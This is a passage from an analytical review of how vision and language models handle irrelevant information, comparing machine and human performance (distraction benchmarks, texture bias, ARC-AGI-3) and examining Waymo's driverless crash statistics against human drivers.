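Recent work has concentrated on models that learn from pictures and text together. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested 18 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that learns to match images with captions, and describes such models as still vulnerable to spurious features. It also criticises tests that use a plain accuracy score, because when a model mistakes one species for a similar-looking one, the score counts the error as if the background had caused it. The paper therefore starts from one picture, such as one of a swan, and makes versions that differ only in background, or only in viewpoint, size, position or rotation.

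*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as objects become less related to their surroundings, which it calls greater semantic distance. As a control, it places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds to measure how well a model recognises them without a scene.

All these tests require a researcher to think of the feature to change. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for associations that nobody anticipated. One model writes a caption for every image in a collection, and a second lists the things mentioned in the captions, such as a smartphone or a brick wall. The method then checks which of these things the model under test spuriously links to a given query.

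The versions of CLIP are components of larger systems, so their results do not directly measure the large assistants that companies sell in 2026. Dependence on backgrounds also varies widely between models, as it did among the robot models that Fei and colleagues tested.

### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

The effect of irrelevant information is even easier to isolate in text, because a researcher can add a sentence without changing any other word. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and called the result GSM-IC. In one problem, Maria's soap costs $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. The researchers added that her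 neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model used the ten months in its calculation and answered $960.

The experiments tested two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. With a prompt that showed one solution worked out step by step, the first model's accuracy fell from 95.0 to 72.4 per cent when an irrelevant sentence was added to each problem. Accuracy was 63.1 per cent when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7 per cent when it was unrelated, such as a statement of someone's shoe size.

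The fall from 95.0 per cent probably overstates the harm done by irrelevant sentences. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. If so, any change of wording would lower the score, and GSM-IC has no control for this comparable to the same-class backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*. But luck cannot explain the difference between related and unrelated sentences, because Shi and colleagues added both kinds to the same set of problems.

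With the same prompt, the model solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This figure also sounds worse than it is, because each problem had about 40 versions. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of solving each version would get all 40 right for only about 13 problems in 100.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) made the extra sentence harder to dismiss. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. For a set called GSM-NoOp, they then added a remark that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

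| Model | Accuracy without the remark | Accuracy with the remark | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 78% |
| Gemma2-27b | 88.3 | 30.0 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 34% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 17% |

Critics have disputed the statistics in another part of the paper, which compares the original problems with the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences between the two are not significant under the critics' assumptions. But the losses in the table are much larger than the variation between sets of problems, which was under five points for these models.

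### Longer reasoning and longer texts

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which lets them identify a sentence as irrelevant but also lets them return to it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine such models on questions that a small child could answer. Typically, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, then given up to five irrelevant mathematical remarks or pieces of computer code, and finally asked how many fruits you have, to which the answer is always two.

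With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. When Gema and colleagues told it to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with the mathematical remarks and to about 80 per cent with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same with the remarks and improved with the code.

Gema and colleagues also tested the models without controlling how long they reasoned. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five mathematical remarks, about 70 per cent of DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were correct, compared with 30 per cent of its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may reason for longer. When Gema and colleagues controlled the amount of reasoning, R1's accuracy on these questions did not fall in the same way.

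In another test, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model sixteen examples of students with their grades largely corrected this, which suggests that it could pick out the relevant input once it had data to compare.

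Irrelevant text sometimes improves a model's answers. Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles, for instance by mentioning the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asking how many rooms there are. Adding more irrelevant puzzles improved o3's answers, apparently because they made the famous one harder to recognise. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a model that completed a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with "love" or "football". After a sentence stating that Russians speak Russian, it favoured "Spanish". The added sentence contains no facts about Argentina, but it shows that the answer should be a language.

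Results from 2026 conflict on whether reasoning protects a model from distractors. *DAGGER* (2026) found that distractors cut the accuracy of a small version of Qwen 2.5 from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent on one set of maths problems. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, but produced about five times as much text per problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) is more pessimistic about reasoning models. It tests them with long distracting documents, written by a language model to match a problem's topic and style without changing its answer.

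In the broadest test, reported in *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. Average accuracy was 58.7 per cent without the passage and 12.3 percentage points lower with it. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. The 17 models that reason by default fell 11.4 percentage points from 66.5 per cent, and the five without a reasoning mode fell 13.9 points from 44.3 per cent. The difference between the two drops could easily be chance. But the reasoning models lost 17 per cent of the answers they would otherwise have got right, while the others lost 31 per cent. On that measure reasoning may help, though five models are too few to settle it.

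Akimitsu tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, which showed no measurable loss, and Qwen3.7 Max, which was the most accurate overall and among the least affected. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served only as graders. The paper is dated 3 August 2026, so it does not cover later models. Recent papers can also use older models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), for example, used Llama 2, which was released in 2023.

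### Do the losses show a lack of understanding?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* likewise takes the errors on GSM-IC as a sign of unstable reasoning. More charitably, the models may treat each problem as an exam question. As Shi and colleagues point out, an exam normally includes only information that the solution needs, so a reader has good reason to look for a use for every number. In their written reasoning, the models that Gema and colleagues studied tried to use everything in the prompt, which the researchers note may often be desirable.

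Some GSM-NoOp problems can be read that way. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about what remains. The exam explanation works less well for other problems, including the kiwi problem, since small kiwis are still kiwis. When another question gave today's prices, asked for today's bill and mentioned that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, o1-preview took 10 per cent off. An exam candidate might also look for a use for the 10 per cent, but using it would mean overlooking what the question asks.

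If exam habits caused the errors, a warning should remove most of them. Shi and colleagues tried adding a line that told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information:

| Model and prompt | Original problem | Extra sentence | Extra sentence and warning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, one worked example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 24% |
| First model, problem split into parts | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 19% |
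| First model, solution as a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 8% |
| First model, no worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 10% |
| Second model, one worked example | 80.0 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 25% |
| Second model, problem split into parts | 81.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 9% |

The warning helped, but never recovered more than a quarter of the loss. Taking the most common of 20 answers helped much more, raising the first model's accuracy from 72.4 to 88.1 per cent with one worked example. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7 per cent of the problems, so the model could nearly always find the solution, but not reliably. This counts against a complete lack of understanding. These models date from 2022, and newer ones may follow a warning better. Instead of a warning, Akimitsu tested a request for a full explanation, which raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the harm from the irrelevant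 passage.

Including irrelevant sentences in worked examples gave mixed results. On GSM-IC, one such example raised the first model's accuracy from 72.4 to 76.8 per cent. On GSM-NoOp, eight made no difference to one model and slightly lowered the accuracy of another. Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that further training would easily solve the problem, but *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training with strong distractors improved accuracy, even on kinds of problem not covered in training.

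There is good evidence that newer models lose less accuracy on the older tests. In the GSM-NoOp results, o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o, and Gema and colleagues found that 2025 models stayed accurate on GSM-IC however long they reasoned. The losses return on harder problems. Akimitsu's models lost about 21 per cent of their correct answers, close to the 24 per cent that the first model lost on GSM-IC, though the economics problems were much harder.

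The two explanations also overlap. If every number in the training problems is needed, the rule "use every number" fits all of them, just as "water means waterbird" fits most of the training pictures. The exam explanation describes how a model could have learned that rule, and Mirzadeh and colleagues describe what happens when the rule fails. Neither the rule nor its failure proves that a model lacks understanding, since Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also lowered the scores of children and some adults.

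### How often distractions occur and what they cost

Researchers often choose difficult distractions for these tests. *Lost in the Noise*, for example, uses instructions to write a document that echoes typical pitfalls and increases "plausible confusion". None of the experiments measures how often such distractions occur in practice. Overall accuracy would fall by about 0.12 points if one question in a hundred contained a passage as harmful as Akimitsu's, and by about 6 points if half of them did.

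Texts that people wrote for other purposes would be more representative. Shi and colleagues tested questions about reports of football games, which naturally contain many facts that a given question doesn't need. The warning raised accuracy on these questions by 1 to 3 points. But the reports have no version without the unneeded facts, so the experiment can't show how much those facts lowered accuracy.

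How much harm an error does depends partly on whether anyone notices it. In Akimitsu's experiment, the final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often with the irrelevant passage (85 per cent) as without it (86 per cent), so a reviewer who checked only for consistency would miss most of the extra errors. The passage also lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated as easy, which a reviewer may be least inclined to check.

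Accuracy also counts every error equally, so on Waterbirds, mistaking a duck for a sparrow lowers the score as much as the reverse. To apply such a test to driving, a developer would have to count misses and false alarms separately and use road records to find out how often each kind of background occurs.

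## Experiments comparing people with machines

A machine's error rate is hard to judge until people have attempted the same task under similar conditions. Researchers have compared people with machines on altered pictures and, more recently, on unfamiliar games.

### Shape, texture and distorted pictures

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. Four standard image networks classified the same pictures.

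Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1 per cent of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. People and networks had both recognised nearly all the original photographs, so accuracy on those photographs did not reveal this difference.

The image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct answer, and participants were told this in their instructions. In ordinary photographs, texture is also good evidence of what an object is. Relying on it becomes a weakness when the texture is missing, and the networks were much less accurate than people on black silhouettes and on drawings of edges. Part of that gap may arise because such pictures look so unlike photographs.

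The training data explain much of the preference for texture. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain an overall shape, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the shapes but made texture useless as a clue. When the small-patch network was trained and tested on these images, it scored only 10.0 per cent on the same measure. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81 per cent of the time in the original experiment. The same design could therefore learn a preference much closer to the human one, but only after people had decided which feature to make uninformative.

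Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), testing 90 people and 52 models on 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, low contrast, rotation and random noise. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and the pictures with conflicting clues. Training on more images helped the models more than new network designs did. The largest training set had 940 million images, compared with about a million in the standard one.

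People had only 200 milliseconds to view each image in that study, and Geirhos and colleagues note that participants might do better with more time, which a driver usually has. The models may also have had an advantage, because a collection of hundreds of millions of web images probably contains some low-contrast and greyscale pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) used new distortions chosen to be unfamiliar even to models trained on such collections, and the best models still matched or outperformed the best human observers.

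Two observers can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different images. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of images by chance, because both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 of them and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05. *Error consistency* measures agreement beyond that level. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two observers agree on 93 per cent of images, their error consistency is 0.025/0.095, or about 0.26. A value of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images.

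In *LAION-C*, error consistency between people and the newer models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The 2021 models mostly failed on the same images as one another, even when their designs differed, perhaps because they had learned the same shortcuts from similar data. Some models trained on very large collections made errors on sketches that were nearly human-like. But on the 12 kinds of image where models were more accurate than people, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. A developer's own sense of which scenes are difficult is therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail.

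Two papers from 2026 refine these measures. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* notes that the score for shape preference ignores accuracy. A model that chose the shape in 48 pictures, the texture in 2 and nonsense in the other 1,230 would score 0.96, the same as people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* also counts how often a model and a person give the same wrong answer. Models that take in both images and text shared people's wrong answers particularly often when images were strongly altered by scrambling their spatial structure or repainting them in another style. People also differ among themselves, and under strong distortion their agreement varies more from one kind of distortion to another, so the fair standard for a model's agreement with people is how well people agree with each other.

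### Learning a game without instructions

Recognising a distorted dog requires knowledge that both people and networks acquired beforehand. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, tests whether a player can learn something new. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, and the player acts by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", and assumed only that players have basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

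Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Because it revised or dropped games that people failed, it almost guaranteed that people would solve 100 per cent of the games. That figure means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that people and models received the same prompt and the same list of available actions.

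The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is *h* actions and a model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original, stricter baseline, which was the second-best result among the ten players. The foundation changed it in April.

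| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

The first score was very low, even allowing for the squaring in the scoring formula. In a game with five levels, a player who finishes just the introductory level, at human speed, scores 6.7 per cent.

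A *harness* is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. It also determines how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

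OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

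François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considers such settings fair if they are general-purpose and available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems closer to equal conditions for comparing models with people, since no participant had to forget their reasoning after each key press. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent is misleading because the two scores come from different harnesses.

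With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. The comparison may somewhat understate what people can do, because participants earned a bonus for each game they solved but nothing for saving actions. The scoring also doesn't count thinking, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, so a model can compute at length before each move. On the other hand, the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

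The high scores do not show how well the models would learn a different kind of task. The games' format was public before the newest models appeared, so developers could have trained on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that they did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. The ARC games also have fixed rules and no element of chance, unlike traffic.

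Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 participants to think aloud as they played these games. Prior knowledge helped both people and language models. People compared a game with something familiar in 25.7 per cent of their successful runs, and language models did so in 21.8 per cent. People correctly identified 4.0 per cent of the rules before seeing them in action, while the models identified between 7.3 and 11.3 per cent, depending on the system.

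People and models differed most clearly in how much detail they gave. People gave a rough description of some rule in 50.0 per cent of successful runs, against 14.3 per cent for the models. One player said an enemy was following their path and planned a detour to lead it away, without working out how far behind it moved. In the same game, a model listed the five rows that a patrolling enemy visited and the length of its round trip. The players may have ignored details they did not need, or they may have noticed them but not mentioned them, since spoken remarks are usually less complete than a model's written notes.

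### The teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours

Yann LeCun asks in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) how an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. People often contrast this with the millions of miles that driverless cars have covered. At 25 miles an hour, 20 hours is only 500 miles, so the difference looks enormous.

The 20 hours leave out nearly everything the teenager already knows. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours, at fourteen and a half hours a day, and has learned to recognise objects, judge speed and distance, and guess what other people are about to do. They may know from childhood that a ball rolling into the road can mean a child is running after it. Half an hour a day as a car passenger from the age of five comes to about 2,200 hours, or 55,000 miles of watching traffic at 25 mph. Evolution has also shaped the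 teenager's brain. A driving model that starts from random weights has none of this. One pretrained on images and text has some of it, but its driving miles also leave out that earlier training.

The comparison also assumes that learning ends with the driving test. In *Crash Risk and Risky Driving Behavior Among Adolescents During Learner and Independent Driving Periods* (2018), Gershon and colleagues recorded teenagers in their own cars. The rate of crashes and near-crashes was about eight times as high in the first three months of driving alone as in the last three months with a supervising adult. Twenty hours may be enough to learn ordinary situations, but new drivers meet unusual ones later, often without anyone beside them to correct mistakes.

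Many of the miles that machines drive are for testing. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, for example, is the distance needed for a statistical test of safety. No teenager could drive that far, and no licensing authority requires such a test. A policy can also learn simple driving from little data, as Codevilla and colleagues showed in a simulator with policies trained on ten hours of recordings.

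A fair experiment would give a pretrained model and a group of teenagers the same hours of practice on the same roads, then test both on ordinary traffic and on staged exceptions. It would still have to account for what the teenagers had learned in the years before their first lesson. People may well learn to drive from less experience than machines, but the figure of 20 hours doesn't measure the difference.

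### What people miss when they ignore things

People are good at ignoring irrelevant things, but they also miss some things that matter. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris showed observers a video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white and one in black, and asked them to count one team's passes. A person in a black gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. Across all versions of the video, 46 per cent of the observers noticed nothing unusual.

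Of the observers who counted the black team's passes, 58 per cent noticed the gorilla, compared with only 27 per cent of those who counted the white team's. Observers following the white team had to ignore black figures, and the gorilla was black. That rule worked for every player but failed for the one exception, the gorilla. A network that has learned to ignore a feature can similarly fail on a rare input where that feature matters.

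Experts can also miss things they are not looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They had pasted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

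A gorilla has no medical meaning, so missing it did not harm the search. In *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021), Williams and colleagues tested abnormalities that do matter medically. When radiologists were looking for lung nodules, about two-thirds missed a large breast mass in the same scan. When asked to report anything abnormal, nearly all of them found it. Their eyesight and training were the same in both cases, so the narrower task must have caused most of the misses.

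Young children filter out less irrelevant information than adults do, which sometimes helps them. In *Costs of Selective Attention* (2017), Plebanek and Sloutsky showed adults and four- and five-year-olds a red shape overlapping a green one and told them to attend to one colour. Adults were better at noticing changes in the attended shape (94 per cent versus 86), but children were better at noticing changes in the other shape (77 per cent versus 63). In a second experiment, the children also remembered more than the adults about features the task did not require.

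A driver who spread their attention as evenly as these children might notice more unusual things but react more slowly to the car in front. Cameras can cover every direction at once, but the software must still select which objects to react to, which involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

### When ignoring information improves predictions

Gigerenzer and Brighton argued in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. One of their main examples is a rule called *take-the-best*. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person considers clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is the capital, and decides by the first clue that distinguishes the two, ignoring the rest. Across 20 data sets, multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, fitted the known cases better (77 per cent against 75), but take-the-best predicted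 new cases more accurately (71 per cent against 68).

Prediction error has two avoidable parts. *Bias* is the error that remains when a method's predictions are averaged over many samples. *Variance* measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance plus noise that no method can remove.

Suppose pedestrians take 10 seconds on average to cross a certain road, which a car's software knows from thousands of observations. Pedestrians with suitcases take 11 seconds on average, but the software has seen only four of them. Individual times vary around each average with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. (All these figures are invented.)

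A rule that ignores suitcases predicts 10 seconds for everyone. For people with suitcases, it has a bias of 1 second, which gives a squared bias of 1, and almost no variance. A rule that predicts the average of the four observed times has no bias, but its variance is 4²/4 = 4. Ignoring the suitcase therefore gives the smaller error, 1 compared with 4. With 16 observations the two rules are equally good, and with 100 the rule that uses suitcases is better because its variance is only 0.16.

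Critics reply that discarding a clue completely is seldom the best choice. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love showed that rules like take-the-best are extreme cases of methods that reduce the influence of uncertain clues without removing it. Less extreme versions usually predicted better. A compromise also predicts better in the suitcase example. If the software gives the four observations a weight of one-fifth and the general average four-fifths, the squared bias is 0.64 and the variance 0.16, and their total of 0.80 is lower than for either of the other rules. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument keeps some force, because nobody can choose the right weight without some idea of how much suitcases matter, and nobody knows that when there are few data.

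People may also rely on such rules less than the theory suggests. *Empirical Tests of a Fast-and-Frugal Heuristic* (Newell, Weston and Shanks, 2003) found that only a third of participants followed take-the-best in every respect.

The argument is also weakest for the exceptions that matter most. Suppose people with walking frames need 20 seconds to cross the same road. A rule that ignores the frame has a squared bias of 100, while a prediction from a single earlier observation has a variance of 16. Ignoring a rare feature helps when its effect is small compared with the noise, but even one example is worth using when the effect is large.

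### Which human advantages have been measured

The 2021 image study found that people outperformed models on sketches, silhouettes and three other kinds of picture, though those models are now five years old. People also cost less. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. People no longer outperform models on most distorted photographs, and they no longer need fewer actions to learn an ARC game.

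The advantage that matters most for driving is the ability to tell which detail of a new situation should change what the driver does. None of these experiments tested that ability on a road. The radiologists' results are a reason not to assume that people have it, since trained radiologists with a narrow task missed a large tumour. Crash records compare people with driverless cars on real roads, but they count outcomes and seldom show what either driver noticed.

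## Crash and incident rates of driverless fleets

In principle, a driverless fleet can be compared with human drivers by dividing each group's crashes by the miles it drove, but the result depends on what counts as a crash and which human drivers are used for comparison. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, because it publishes how many miles its cars have driven without anyone at the wheel.

### Making the two records comparable

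The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021. Until June 2025, its order covered almost any physical contact, and one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41 per cent of the vehicle collisions Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

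Figures for human drivers come from police records, which contain few minor collisions. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Comparing the raw records would make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

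Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. It describes the method in a journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and applies it on a safety data page that it updates regularly. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human figure, on the assumption that 32 per cent are never reported to police. Its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this adjustment, and would have about 74 per cent fewer without it. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so any under-reporting there makes human drivers look safer than they are.

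The choice of area can affect the human crash rate more than the adjustment for unreported crashes does. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For San Francisco, this gives human drivers 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS summary, used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got 1.27. Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes would lower Waymo's figure only to about 4.6. The two figures cover different years, but geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. The lower rate probably understates how often people crash on the streets where the driverless cars operated.

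Analysts also have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash, but the human total includes both cars' miles. When a Waymo collides with a human driver, the fleet total includes only the Waymo's miles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem about 70 per cent worse if an analyst compared its crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate.

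### How much less often Waymo's cars crash

In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on more than 220 million miles up to the end of March. With data up to the end of June, the figure is 95 per cent. Waymo had earlier given 92 per cent for the period up to December 2025. The company publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the approximate counts follow from those:

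| Data up to | Miles without a driver | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The rise from 92 to 95 per cent is weak evidence that the cars improved. At their earlier rate, they would have had about two serious crashes in another 100 million miles, so having none could easily be luck. The latest figure may also change, because Waymo lists the severity of a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report. With only three crashes counted, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, though even the low end would be a large improvement.

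Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check, although they too relied on Waymo for the mileage. They studied about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through 2024. To make Waymo's crashes comparable with police records, they read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. At least two of the three readers had to agree, and "maybes" were included. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

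This is a reduction of 68 per cent. The figure covers every crash serious enough to report, most of which injured nobody, so it doesn't conflict with Waymo's 94 per cent. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's 82.

The researchers' method depends on judgement, but only a large error would remove the difference. Human drivers would have had about 203 reported crashes over the same distance. For Waymo to match that number, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out, or 45 per cent. Across all the automated cars in the study, companies reported police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes the researchers excluded and 68 per cent of those they rated as clearly reportable.

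The uncertainty in the study's comparison comes almost entirely from the small number of driverless crashes. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that the study compares a handful of these with millions of human crashes, but the larger human sample only makes the human rate more certain. With 64 driverless crashes where about 203 would be expected, the true reduction probably lies between 60 and 75 per cent. Estimates for individual cities are less certain because they are based on fewer crashes. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

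### Which drivers and which conditions

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars travelling empty. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison were empty. Airbag data help separate this effect from that of driving, since a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injuries.

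The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless cars replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show whether driverless cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so analysts cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Driverless cars may also crash less because they are newer. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

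All these results apply only within Waymo's *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, times and other conditions in which the system is permitted to operate. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparisons leave out freeways, and the cities have little snow. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS comparison, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27 per cent for human drivers. This may be because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, but that cannot be checked without mileage by time of day.

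### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

No other fleet has a comparable published record. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, which Amazon owns. They classed none of the Zoox crashes as driverless. Neither company published the mileage needed to turn its count into a crash rate.

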